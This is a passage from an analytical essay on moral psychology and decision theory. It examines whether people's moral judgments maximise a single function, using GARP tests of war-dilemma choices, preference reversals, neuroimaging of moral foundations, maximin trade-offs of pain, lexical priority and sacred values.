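The contrast may also have more to do with thinking about people than with morality, since judging a robbery requires some thought about what the robber intended and judging an area does not. Zhu and colleagues avoided a social control task, such as judging faces, because it might itself have triggered moral thoughts. They suggest that later experiments compare moral choices with judgments of beauty or taste, which would be a fairer test of a common currency because people value beauty and taste.

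Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Ugazio and colleagues found a moral value signal in the vmPFC, and both groups suggest that this region is mainly involved when people trade moral concerns against money. But Shenhav and Greene's dilemmas pitted harm against lives without offering money for either choice, and they still engaged the vmPFC. Perhaps the region is needed when considerations of different kinds conflict, as when killing someone would save others. That would explain why no signal appeared when people only compared the severity of two violations, but not why none appeared in the organ dilemma, where the students had to weigh the number of lives against what the patient deserved.

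## Whether moral judgments are consistent enough to come from one function

Brain scans have not settled whether moral considerations end up on a single scale. Economists can still test whether people optimise in the choice sense, because the test uses only people's judgments.

### Inferring a ranking from choices

The test uses revealed preference, which means inferring how a person ranks options from what they choose. Someone who takes *x* when *y* was available reveals that they rank *x* at least as high as *y*. If the same person later takes *y* when *z* was available, they have also ranked *x* at least as high as *z*, even if they never compared the two.

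Choices can contradict one another only if some options rank strictly above others. A person who thought every option equally good could choose anything without contradiction, so a function that gives every option the same number fits any series of choices. Economists exclude this function by assuming that more of a good thing is better. Suppose a person chose *x* when *y* was available, and *z* has less of something good than *y* and no more of anything else. Then the person has ranked *x* strictly above *z*.

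The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that these rankings never contradict each other. If a chain of choices ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, no other choice may rank *y* strictly above *x*.

Anyone who always maximises a function in which more is better satisfies GARP. Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, proves the converse for a shopper who divides a budget between goods at given prices. If a finite series of such choices satisfies GARP, there is a function that the shopper could have been maximising. The function can be continuous, increasing in every good and concave (roughly, each extra unit of a good adds no more than the one before). The theorem guarantees only that such a function exists, and many other functions usually fit the same choices.

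### The war dilemma

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied GARP to moral judgment. The usual trolley dilemmas offer only two extreme answers, so the researchers wrote a dilemma that also allows compromises. Country A is certain to win a war against country B and must decide how to end it. If A uses only conventional weapons, many soldiers on both sides will die but almost no civilians. If A bombs B's cities, civilians will die, but B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. A can also combine the two strategies.

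In one scenario, 6 million soldiers are at risk, and killing 3 million civilians would save them all. The options, written as millions of civilians spared and millions of soldiers saved, are (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4) and (0, 6). Sparing all the civilians is the deontological answer. Saving all the soldiers is the utilitarian answer because it leaves the most people alive. The other two options are compromises. In another scenario, 7 million soldiers are at risk, killing 2 million civilians would save them all, and the options are (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 7).

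Someone who chooses (0, 6) in the first scenario and (1, 3) in the second violates GARP:

1. They chose (0, 6) when (1, 4) was available, so they rank (0, 6) at least as high as (1, 4).
2. (1, 4) is better than (1, 3), because it spares as many civilians and saves a million more soldiers. They therefore rank (0, 6) above (1, 3).
3. They chose (1, 3) when (0, 7) was available, so they rank (1, 3) at least as high as (0, 7).
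4. (0, 7) is better than (0, 6), so they rank (1, 3) above (0, 6), which contradicts step 2.

This person would kill every available civilian when each death saves two soldiers, but not when each death saves three and a half.

Afriat's theorem does not apply directly here, because people chose from short lists rather than from every possible division of lives. But with any finite list, if the rankings contain no contradictions, some function fits the choices, though it might not be concave.

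### A system for moral trade-offs

Guzmán and colleagues tested a hypothesis about the mind as well as the consistency of its judgments. They propose that natural selection gave people a "moral trade-off system" with three parts. One part weighs the conflicting values and builds a rightness function, which assigns a level of rightness to every solution the person can conceive of. Another works out which solutions are available, and the last finds the one among them with the highest rightness. People are aware only of the result, a feeling that one option is the most right.

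In one example, a forager has caught too few fish to feed a sick brother and considers stealing from a neighbour. How many fish it feels right to take, if any, depends on how ill the brother is, how much the neighbour would suffer, and how she has behaved in the past. Her welfare would probably count for more if she had been generous. The system builds the function for this one situation and discards it afterwards.

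Guzmán and colleagues say that rightness functions exist in the mind for as long as the person is facing the dilemma. Their hypothesis is therefore about optimising in the mechanism sense, but GARP tests only for optimising in the choice sense.

### What people chose

The researchers recruited the 1,745 participants, all American adults, online in 2016. Each participant judged 21 scenarios, in which 2 to 7 million soldiers were at risk and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. The researchers asked for the option that felt morally right, which might differ from the one the participant thought was right.

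Each participant went through the 21 scenarios twice, each time with a different description of the war, which Guzmán and colleagues call a frame. In one frame, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts, so both groups were unwilling. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

| Pattern over 21 scenarios | Civilians willing | Both unwilling | Soldiers willing |
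|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised at least once | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Switched between the two extremes | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Always saved the most lives | 29% | 17% | 10% |
| Always spared every civilian | 9% | 14% | 36% |
| Compromisers who never violated GARP | 64% | 59% | 58% |

Across both frames, 71% of people compromised at least once. Few of these compromises look like slips, because in each frame 85% of the people who compromised did so at least three times, and they took a compromise 58% of the time when one was available.

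Of all participants, 71% to 78% never violated GARP within a frame. Simulated people who answered at random made a median of 61 violations out of a possible 152. The totals are this high because one contradiction can count as many violations. In an example from Guzmán and colleagues, three choices produce a loop of five options, which counts as 15 violations. The researchers also simulated people who responded to the number of soldiers saved per civilian as the participants did on average, but who answered each scenario independently. These simulated people made a median of 45 violations when both groups were unwilling.

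The judgments also changed sensibly with the frame. Guzmán and colleagues reasoned that people who consent to a war should bear at least as much of its harm as people who don't. Among the participants, 78% changed some answers between frames, and 69% never changed one in the wrong direction. Fewer than 1% of the simulated people did that well.

### The weight of a civilian

To estimate how much each group's lives counted, the researchers averaged the answers to each scenario and fitted a rightness function to the averages:

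$$v(c,s)=\alpha^{1/\sigma}\,c^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}\,s^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Here *c* is the number of civilians spared, *s* is the number of soldiers saved, and α is the weight on civilians, from 0 to 1. The other parameter, σ, controls how strongly the answers respond to the number of soldiers that each civilian death would save. The estimates of σ were close to 2 in every frame, and with σ at exactly 2 the function becomes much simpler:

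$$v(c,s)=\sqrt{\alpha c}+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)s}$$

The weight on civilians was 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, 0.61 when both groups were unwilling and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. These are the resulting values for the scenario with 6 million soldiers at risk:

| Option | Civilians willing (α = 0.49) | Both unwilling (α = 0.61) | Soldiers willing (α = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
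| (3, 0) | 1.21 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| (2, 2) | 2.00 | 1.99 | **1.90** |
| (1, 4) | **2.13** | **2.03** | 1.79 |
| (0, 6) | 1.75 | 1.53 | 1.10 |

The best option spares 1 million civilians in the first two frames and 2 million when the soldiers are volunteers.

The square roots produce the compromises because they make the first million lives saved in a group count for more than the second million, so it is usually best to save some people in each group. If the function were a plain weighted sum that counted one civilian as, say, 2.5 soldiers, the best answer would nearly always be to kill all the civilians or none, depending on whether each civilian death saved more or fewer than 2.5 soldiers.

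The function accounts for over 99% of the variation in the averages, but averages can obscure large differences between people. When the soldiers were volunteers, 36% of participants never sacrificed a civilian, so the weight of 0.80 partly reflects how many people refused altogether and may not be the weight that any individual gave to civilians.

### How hard the test was to pass

People who give the same extreme answer every time can't violate GARP. In the frame with volunteer soldiers, they made up 46% of participants, and so about 60% of those who passed. Those who always spared the civilians may have been unwilling to sacrifice a civilian for any number of soldiers, or may just have valued one civilian more than seven soldiers, the highest rate offered.

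The number of options also affects how hard the test is to pass. Six of the 21 scenarios offered only two options, sparing 1 million civilians or saving between 2 and 7 million soldiers, depending on the scenario. Seven of the 64 possible ways to answer these six scenarios satisfy GARP, so a person flipping a coin would pass on these alone about 11% of the time. The scenarios with more options make the whole test much harder, and almost no random responder passed it. The whole test is less sensitive to occasional errors than to random responding. When Guzmán and colleagues randomly changed one answer from each person who had never violated GARP in the frame with both groups unwilling, 39% of the altered series still contained no violation.

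The compromisers are the most informative group, because they could easily have failed. In every frame, well over half of them made no violations and about 90% made seven or fewer. They also did no worse when consistency was harder. Random answers produce the most violations in a series with six or seven compromises, yet when both groups were unwilling, 90% of the people who compromised that often made seven violations or fewer. The researchers compared them with simulated people who gave consistent extreme answers apart from the same number of accidental compromises, and only 27% of the simulated people made seven or fewer.

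Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the compromisers must have been maximising rightness. They argue that nobody could stay consistent by conscious reasoning, because that would mean keeping track of up to 435 rankings between pairs of options. They also argue that no inflexible rule produces compromises that satisfy GARP.

The claim about rules is wrong. Suppose someone always picks the middle option on the list or, if there are two, the one that saves more soldiers. This person compromises in all 15 scenarios that allow it and never violates GARP, because the options they pick fit into one ranking, from (3, 3) down to (0, 2). They don't have to remember earlier answers or compare the value of a civilian with that of a soldier.

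Few participants can have followed this rule, since most compromisers often chose an extreme option when a compromise was available, and most people changed their answers when the question was framed differently. But a person can satisfy GARP without computing how right anything is, like the nurse who sorts casualties with a flowchart. The experiment is good evidence that most people's judgments were far from random, but weaker evidence that a mental system maximises rightness.

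### Whether the ban on harm is negotiable

The compromises bear more directly on Cushman and Greene's 2012 suggestion, as Guzmán and colleagues report it, that moral dilemmas feel intractable because the mind treats some of its own outputs as "absolute demands, rather than fungible preferences". Someone choosing between two restaurants can weigh price against quality. But the prospect of killing an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm that forbids the act, and nothing can be weighed against the alarm. Cushman and Greene acknowledged that the idea was speculative and called for a test.

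If killing civilians sets off such an alarm, a compromise that kills 1 million of them should feel as forbidden as one that kills 3 million. People might obey the alarm or override it, but they should have no reason to compromise. Most participants compromised often, so Guzmán and colleagues reject the claim.

Greene responded in February 2023 with a letter to the same journal, whose title stated that dual-process theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) report in *Reply to Greene* that he cited the scanning study by Shenhav and Greene as a version of the theory that integrates emotion and reasoning. They answer that this study covered only extreme options and that its model has no procedure for finding the best compromise. They accept that a dual-process model can respond to the number of soldiers saved, but their simulations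 showed that this is not enough to satisfy GARP. They conclude that no version of dual-process theory can account for people who compromised and still satisfied GARP.

That conclusion goes too far. The fitted function is a sum of two terms, one for civilians spared and one for soldiers saved. If an emotional response supplied most of the first term and cost-benefit reasoning most of the second, and the brain added them and chose the option with the highest total, the judgments would satisfy GARP. Greene has not specified such a model, so Cosmides and colleagues are right that the existing theory does not predict their result. However, the result counts only against models in which one process vetoes the other, and not against two-process models in general.

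The evidence against a veto is also limited to this case. Participants judged what a foreign country should do in a war, and nobody in the story pushes anyone to their death. Someone who believes in the alarm could say that distant bombing doesn't trigger it, or triggers it only in participants who always spared the civilians.

### Judgments that reverse with the question

Everyone in the war experiment answered the same type of question throughout. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) varied the type of question in six studies with 719 people. The questions were about two killings, a direct, violent one that saves many people and an indirect one that saves only a few. If a single function ranks the two acts, the ranking should not depend on the type of question.

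An earlier conference poster from the project, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), reports that participants asked to choose between killing one person directly to save 100 and killing one indirectly to save five judged the direct killing more right in 60% of cases. Others did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing number to make the two acts equally right. Someone who answered that a direct killing would have to save 20 people to match the indirect one would be implying that a direct killing that saves 100 is more right. By this measure, participants favoured the direct killing in 92% of cases.

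That comparison was between different people, but the reversal also occurred within individuals. When 134 students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, they favoured the direct killing in 86% of cases when matching and 53% when choosing or rating. This 33-point gap is too large to be explained by a few careless answers.

Ratings also depended on whether people saw the acts together or separately. When each person saw only one type of killing, the direct killing received a worse average rating (0.13) than the indirect one (1.32). When people saw both side by side, the averages were 0.59 for the direct killing and 0.50 for the indirect one. The change was statistically significant, but the second pair of ratings is almost equal rather than clearly in favour of the direct killing.

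*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) found the same pattern in 500 people comparing cancer treatments. Participants gave more weight to survival, relative to the patients' suffering, when they matched the treatments by filling in a number than when they chose between them or rated them. This is probably because filling in a number makes people attend to numbers, while choosing and rating give more influence to whatever provokes a strong feeling.

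### Adding an option that nobody should want

A function that scores each option separately also implies that adding a worse option shouldn't change how a person ranks the others. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested this by looking for the attraction effect, a pattern familiar from research on shopping and gambling. In one of their problems, a hurricane has hit a town. Rescue plan A has a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and plan B has a 30% chance of saving 33. A third plan is a decoy. In one version, the decoy has a 40% chance of saving 22 people, which makes it plainly worse than A but not B. In the other, it has a 25% chance of saving 33, which makes it plainly worse than B.

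Most of the 51 students chose the same plan both times. With decoys like these, which were worse in one respect, 84% of the switches between A and B were towards the plan the decoy made look good. With control decoys, which were worse than both plans, the figure was 33%.

The effect was smaller and less regular in more varied dilemmas, such as which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail. With the same kind of decoy, 475 people in one experiment switched their choice in the expected direction in 22% of pairs and in the opposite direction in 15%. In another experiment, 456 people answered both versions in one session, and the figures were 10% and 5%. The switches in the opposite direction roughly indicate how often people change their minds for no particular reason, so the decoys probably account for only five to seven percentage points.

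This is a milder problem for a single function than the reversals between choosing and matching. The researchers made the serious options about equally attractive. Plan A saves 10 people on average and plan B saves 9.9, so a small influence could change the choice with little effect on the expected number of people saved. Hao and Lewis don't regard the effect as irrational. They favour a model in which people estimate each option's value imperfectly, also compare the options feature by feature, and pick the one that looks best given both kinds of information. In this model, the decoy shifts choices even though the person is maximising a single value.

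### One function or a new one each time

These findings are compatible because GARP is tested on answers to the same type of question within one frame, while the reversals appear when the question changes. Within a frame, most people's moral judgments are consistent enough to count as optimising in the choice sense. It is harder to say whether a function that changes between frames is still one objective.

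The judgments could still come from one function if a fixed rule sets the weights. The weight on a civilian would then depend on who had agreed to the war, and a larger function with willingness as an input would cover all three frames. But anyone can build such a function after the fact by listing the frames and the weight for each. A real rule should also predict the weight in an untested frame.

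For example, the ratio of the civilians' weight to the soldiers' weight was about 1.56 when both groups were unwilling. It rose to 4 when the soldiers volunteered, and fell to 0.96 when the civilians supported the war. Guzmán and colleagues did not include a frame in which both groups were willing, but if each group's consent multiplies the ratio by a fixed amount, the ratio in that frame should be about 2.5, which corresponds to a weight of 0.71 on civilians.

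Even a successful prediction would not establish the content sense, which requires the function to measure the same moral value in every situation. That value might be, for example, minimising harm to people who did not consent to it, but the war dilemma can't show whether it also guides how people share food or punish a thief.

The matching tasks are harder to reconcile with a single function. Willingness to fight is a plausible reason to weigh someone's life differently, but being asked to fill in a number is not. A single function could produce both sets of answers only if it treated the form of the question as one of the things that make a killing right or wrong.

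## Several moral values and the limits on trading between them

Most of the experiments so far set lives against an aversion to causing harm. People also condemn lying, disloyalty and desecration, and some insist that certain values have no price. This variety might seem to rule out a single moral objective, but the argument runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

- People respond to many moral considerations.
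- Different brain systems handle different considerations.
- Some considerations can't be exchanged for others, so no gain in one makes up for a loss in another.

Of the three claims, only the one about exchange implies a limit on trading. Someone choosing a melon uses different senses, and so different parts of the brain, to judge its smell and the sound it makes when tapped, but a sweeter smell can still make up for a duller sound. A limit on trading also doesn't require separate systems. A clerk putting names in alphabetical order reads every letter in the same way, but an early second letter never makes up for a late first one.

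### Different systems for different wrongs

Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2011), in *Is Morality Unified?*, scanned 38 people as they judged whether the acts in short stories were wrong. Each moral story was about physical harm, dishonesty or a disgusting sexual act, and other stories were morally neutral. The researchers had first tested the stories on 75 people. They kept a moral story only if at least 80% put it in the intended category, at most 20% put it in either of the others, and between 30% and 70% thought the act wrong.

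Parkinson and colleagues compared the stories that each person had judged wrong with the neutral ones. Harmful acts produced more activity in areas linked to understanding actions, dishonest acts in areas linked to thinking about other minds (including the TPJ on both sides), and disgusting acts in areas linked to emotion (including the amygdala). Only one small cluster, in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, responded to all three kinds of wrong. It also responded to harmful and dishonest acts that people had judged not wrong, so it doesn't seem to signal wrongness. The researchers suggest that it helps people evaluate others in ambiguous situations.

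This is good evidence that the brain treats stories about violence, deceit and sex differently, but readers would need different knowledge to follow each kind of story even if they judged no one. The disgusting stories were also more emotional than the others. Within each category, the researchers found no significant difference between acts that people judged wrong and acts they judged not wrong, and they say the study lacked the statistical power to find one. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people process the content of a story than of how they reach a verdict on it.

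Later studies have mostly used Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people are innately prepared to moralise about care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In a 2023 study, Frederic Hopp, René Weber and colleagues scanned 64 people while they rated violations of these foundations and breaches of social convention, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, moral violations of every kind engaged a shared network that included the medial prefrontal cortex, the TPJ and the posterior cingulate. But the fine pattern of activity within this network differed between foundations, and a machine-learning program could reliably identify from it which foundation a person was judging.

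Hopp compares this with vision. Pictures of houses and faces activate the same region, but the pattern of activity within it reveals which of the two a person is looking at. He concludes that the unified and plural views of morality are "not necessarily mutually exclusive".

Successful decoding doesn't prove that the foundations can't be traded against each other. Suppose that one patch of cortex responds to lies and another to injuries, each more strongly for worse acts. In the first patch, a white lie produces a response of 1 and perjury a response of 6. In the second, a shove produces 2 and a stabbing 9. A program could tell lies from injuries perfectly by checking which patch was active. Another region could still add the two signals and so place all four acts on one scale, at 1, 2, 6 and 9. The program would be just as accurate if no region added them, or if any injury, however slight,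 counted as worse than any lie.

Decoding also doesn't show that the brain is divided along the theory's lines, because a program can exploit any reliable difference between the stories. Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *A functional neuroimaging investigation of Moral Foundations Theory*, looked instead for independent patterns of activity in 27 people who judged 120 such stories. Two patterns were significant, and neither matched a single foundation. They also tested the theory's division between foundations that protect individuals (care and fairness) and those that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). This division appeared in the brain data only when authority was left out. The researchers call the result partial evidence for separate modules, and point out that the theory describes how the mind is organised, so a different organisation in the brain would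 not refute it.

The number of dimensions also depends on the material. In *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference*, Chen, Santavirta and colleagues (2026) scanned 96 people watching a feature film about the Finnish Civil War and had 43 others rate its moral content every few seconds. The ratings fell into four groups, which the researchers named virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. Each group was associated with its own pattern of brain activity, although the TPJ and the inferior parietal lobe responded to all four. But the groups reflect which qualities appeared together on screen. If the kind characters in a film are also the loyal ones, viewers will give kindness and loyalty similar ratings.

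Other results suggest the brain does put different wrongs on a common scale. In *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations*, Hopp, Youk and colleagues used several sets of brain scans from 151 people to predict how wrong people judged an act to be, not just which kind of wrong it was. They conclude that the brain computes degrees of wrongness through a shared code spread over many regions. *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* adds some behavioural evidence. A single function described how disgusting stimuli changed people's responses in a task about harm and a task about dishonesty. The direction of the change depended on how sensitive each person was to disgust. The researchers suggest that disgust acts at a late stage, after separate networks have processed what is distinctive about each kind of act.

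### Harm to one person or to a group

People with several moral values must sometimes sacrifice one for another, but the studies of moral foundations did not ask anyone to do so. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 68 people in South Korea choose between two ways of distributing pain, and analysed brain scans from 52 of them.

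The pain came from the cold-pressor test, in which a person endures very cold water. Each participant first did the test for 20 seconds, then chose on each trial whether one person would do it for a longer time or three or four people would each do it for a shorter time. All times were between 30 and 180 seconds. The one person's time was never shorter than each group member's and never longer than the group's total. Participants believed that the researchers might carry out one of their choices on real people, but this was a cover story.

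Two principles conflict in the task. A utilitarian minimises total pain and so gives it to the one person. Someone who follows maximin, which means choosing the option in which the worst-off person fares best, spreads the pain over the group. Zoh and colleagues call this choice Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who gave the worst-off priority over efficiency.

Participants chose the Rawlsian option on 59% of trials. On average, they imposed about 68 seconds of extra total pain to avoid singling out one person.

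The researchers also tested for what they call a Kantian preference, a reluctance to take an active part in harming someone. In two thirds of the trials, a lever already pointed at either the one person or the group, and this default took effect unless the participant pressed a button. Participants showed no general tendency to leave the lever alone. The default changed their choices only when it favoured the group, which they then chose even more often than when there was no default.

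Zoh and colleagues conclude that concern for the worst-off overrode any reluctance to act. That seems right for most choices, but some reluctance may have remained. People chose the group significantly more often when it was the default than when the one person was, as they would if they slightly disliked intervening. The researchers call this partial support for the Kantian prediction. Both options hurt somebody, so the task can't show whether people would refuse to hurt anyone at all.

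### The maximin weight and the threshold

The model that best fitted the choices gives the advantage of harming the one person as

$$\Delta U=(1-\alpha)\,(N C_{\text{group}}-C_{\text{one}})-\alpha\,(C_{\text{one}}-C_{\text{group}}+\varphi)$$

Here *C*<sub>one</sub> is how long the one person would suffer, *C*<sub>group</sub> is how long each member of the group would suffer, and *N* is the size of the group. The first bracket is the total pain avoided by choosing the one person. The second is how much worse off that person would be than a member of the group, adjusted by a constant φ. The weight α runs from 0, for someone who considers only the total, to 1, for someone who considers only the worst-off. A positive Δ*U* favours the one person. (This follows from the paper's formulas, although its wording gives the reverse.) As in Crockett's model of money and shocks, another parameter determines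 how closely choices follow Δ*U*.

The group-level estimate of α was 0.95, and that of φ was about −10 seconds. With a φ of −10, the one person can suffer 10 seconds more than each of the others before the difference counts against choosing them. Zoh and colleagues interpret φ as a threshold for how much extra pain it is acceptable to impose on one person. The table applies the estimates to a group of three who would each suffer for 60 seconds:

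| Pain for the one person | Total pain avoided | Extra pain for the one person | Δ*U* with φ = −10 | Δ*U* with φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 seconds | 110 | 10 | +5.5 | −4.0 |
| 90 seconds | 90 | 30 | −14.5 | −24.0 |
| 150 seconds | 30 | 90 | −74.5 | −84.0 |

With the threshold, the two options are equally good when the one person would suffer for 75.5 seconds. Adding a fourth member to the group, who would also suffer for 60 seconds, raises this figure by only 3 seconds. Total pain still had some influence. Fixing α at 1 made the model's predictions much worse, and fixing it at 0 made them even worse.

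The threshold, φ, helps to explain how a weight of 0.95 can go with a Rawlsian choice on only 59% of trials, because it favours the one person whenever the extra pain is small. It varied widely between participants, and some had a positive φ, meaning they leaned towards protecting the one person even when everyone would suffer equally. Dropping φ also worsened the model's predictions.

The researchers relate φ to Rawls's idea of terms that everyone could reasonably accept, but the choices alone don't support such a specific interpretation. φ is a constant that makes one option more or less attractive regardless of the amounts of pain, so it could equally reflect a general tendency to favour individuals or groups.

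### Separate brain correlates

Across participants, α and φ were not significantly correlated (0.13), and they were associated with activity in different brain regions. Activity in the right TPJ and two frontal areas rose with the extra pain the one person would suffer. In people with a higher α, this extra pain produced a stronger response in the insula and several frontal and parietal areas, and a weaker one in the vmPFC. The researchers also compared pairs of participants and found that those with similar thresholds (φ) had similar activity in the caudate (part of the striatum) and the cingulate gyrus in response to the worst-off person's pain.

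Zoh and colleagues conclude that concern for the individual has two parts, which depend on different computations and brain systems. The evidence for a contrast between regions is weaker than this suggests, because the researchers used a different method for each parameter and did not directly test whether a region was more closely related to one than to the other. They caution that they did not fix the sample size in advance, that the pandemic limited recruitment, and that moral judgments may differ outside South Korea. They call for replication with larger samples.

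They go too far in suggesting that earlier findings of Kantian preferences may really reflect concern for the worst-off. In the footbridge dilemma, the worst-off person dies whether or not anyone pushes the man. Maximin therefore ranks the two options equally and can't explain why so many people refuse to push.

### One objective with separable parts

The model can be read as one objective or as several. Its two parts vary independently between people, but they produce a single number, and the choice depends on that number. In the choice sense, a person whose answers follow this formula therefore optimises one objective, however many brain regions contribute.

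Even the two moral principles can be combined into one. Leaving φ aside, the formula counts each second of suffering as 1 for the worst-off person and 0.05 for anyone else. This amounts to minimising total pain, with twenty times as much weight on the person who suffers most. Calling that one value or a compromise between two is largely a choice of description.

To optimise in the mechanism sense, the brain would also have to compute Δ*U*. Separate neural correlates for α and φ are compatible with this, but they don't show that it does.

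The participants also did not follow Rawls strictly. A strict Rawlsian, who gives the worst-off absolute priority, would accept any amount of extra pain for the group, provided that nobody in it suffered more than the one person would have. With an α of 0.95, a large enough reduction in total pain can still outweigh a small difference for the worst-off.

### Lexical priority

Absolute priority of this kind is called lexical, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. Options are ranked by one consideration, and a second counts only when they tie on the first. For example, a person might always choose the act that violates fewer rights, and compare the number of lives saved only when the acts violate the same number of rights.

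Lexical priority forbids exchange, but it doesn't always rule out a moral objective in the choice sense. If rights violations come in whole numbers, this function reproduces the person's ranking:

$$V=-r+\frac{n}{1+n}$$

Here *r* is the number of violations and *n* is the number of lives saved. The fraction rises with every life saved but never reaches 1, so it cannot make up for even one violation. An act that violates one right and saves a million people scores just below 0, while doing nothing scores exactly 0.

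No such function exists if both considerations vary continuously, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954. Suppose that *x* measures how well an act respects rights and *y* measures how much good it does, that both can take any value from 0 to 1, and that *x* has lexical priority. The proof assumes that some function *V* represents the ranking and derives a contradiction:

1. For each value of *x*, the act (*x*, 1) is better than (*x*, 0), so *V* must give it a higher number. There is a gap between the two numbers.
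2. If one value of *x* is higher than another, even its worst act beats the best act at the lower value. The gaps for different values of *x* therefore never overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, meaning one whole number divided by another. Since the gaps do not overlap, each value of *x* gets a fraction of its own.
4. It is possible to list all the fractions one after another, but not all the numbers between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions to go round, so *V* cannot exist.

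The difficulty comes from the sudden jumps in the ranking, where the smallest loss of *x* outweighs any gain in *y*. A lexical priority creates these jumps, but a very large weight on *x* does not. Debreu also proved that, under quite general conditions, a ranking without such jumps can be represented by a function.

Risk can make the first consideration continuous even when violations come in whole numbers, because the probability of a violation can take any value between 0 and 1. If someone gave lexical priority to minimising this probability, and then maximised the expected number of lives saved, no real-valued function could represent their preferences. They would also have to refuse to save a city if doing so added a one-in-a-billion risk of violating a right. Few people live like this, since even driving to the shops puts pedestrians at some small risk.

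No experiment can detect Debreu's problem directly, because a very large weight on one value fits any finite series of lexical choices or vetoes. Researchers can only increase what people must give up to protect that value and see whether they still protect it.

### Sacred values

In this research, a sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for other things, particularly money. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) tried to buy such values from 43 people, 32 of whom were in a scanner for the earlier stages. Participants first read statements such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are willing to kill an innocent human being", one at a time. They then chose between each statement and its opposite, making 62 choices in all.

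After the scan, the researchers offered participants real money to reverse their answers and sign a document that included the reversed statements. For each answer, a participant could name a price from $1 to $100 or refuse to sell. Two dice then determined whether the sale went ahead and at what price. The researchers classified an answer as sacred if the participant refused to sell it.

On average, people put 59% of their answers up for sale, though individuals ranged from 8% to 100%. They most often refused to sell statements about the sanctity of human life, especially the lives of children. In a survey 6 to 14 months later, they said they had chosen 73% of their sacred answers by thinking about right and wrong, compared with 28% of the answers they had been willing to sell.

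The researchers then went back to the first-stage scans, taken before participants knew about the sale. Statements that later proved sacred had produced more activity in the left TPJ and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region linked to retrieving rules, but not in regions linked to value. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules rather than by comparing costs and benefits.

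The result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. At the first stage nobody had made an offer, so there was nothing to weigh against the value. It is also risky to infer a refusal to trade from TPJ activity, although the evidence for this concerns the right TPJ and not the left. In the experiment by Zoh and colleagues, the right TPJ tracked a kind of harm that people did trade against total pain, and Ugazio and colleagues linked it to a moral value that people traded against lives.

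The offers were also small, because the researchers paid each participant the average over all the answers, sold and unsold. Selling one more answer could add at most about $1.60 to a participant's earnings, and refusing that amount doesn't show that a value is beyond price. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have made little difference, because requests became rarer as prices approached $100. But that pattern comes from answers people were willing to sell, so it is weak evidence of what would have tempted those who refused.

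For every pair of statements, more people offered to sell their answer for real money than had earlier said they would change their behaviour for hypothetical money. But for a believer, the hypothetical change could mean renouncing God for life, while the sale required only signing a document that bound nobody.

Evidence from more committed people is consistent with the scans. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports that supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for others. They gave the ratings for sacred values about 0.8 seconds faster, with less activity in the dlPFC and parietal cortex, and nearly all of those values were still sacred to them six months later. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, warns that researchers selected such samples for their ideological extremity, which limits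 what they reveal about other people. The speed is also ambiguous, since a person may answer quickly because they are not weighing anything, or because one side is so much heavier that the comparison takes very little time.

### Taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for exchanging a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as money, and "tragic trade-off" for a choice between two sacred values. In a 2000 study by Tetlock and colleagues, people read about a hospital administrator who could either save a dying child or spend the money on other hospital needs. Readers judged him more harshly if he thought about it for a long time, even when he finally saved the child, apparently because he had treated the child's life as something with a price. When he had to choose between two dying children, thinking for a long time made him look better.

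This outrage is a barrier to trading, but hospitals must still make such trades because their budgets are limited. Tetlock found that people often tolerate these trades when they are described differently. For instance, some opponents of a market in human organs became less opposed when asked to suppose that it was the only way to save lives and that the poor would receive help to buy organs.

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that many people who call a value absolute will give it up if the harm is small or unlikely enough and the benefit large enough. Some also changed their minds when asked to think of counterexamples. These results agree with the compromises that most people accepted in the war dilemma. They also agree with the model that described most people's cheating, in which a large enough payment would outweigh a fixed moral cost.

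Money can also make a refusal firmer. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something sacred, such as land or the right of return. Among people who held the value sacred, adding money to the deal increased support for violent opposition. Support for violence fell when the other side also gave up something sacred to it. A simple lexical rule predicts neither change, because it requires the same refusal with or without the money and gives no weight to the other side's losses. Participants may have seen the offer of money as an insult, which made the whole deal worse.

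Changes in stakes and changes in wording therefore test different things. If a person rejects a trade when ten lives are at stake but accepts it when ten thousand are, the value they gave up had a finite weight. If they accept a payment for an organ once someone calls it a contribution to funeral expenses, they may still believe that nobody should ever sell a part of the body, but no longer count this payment as a sale.

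## One ideal approximated by several mental shortcuts

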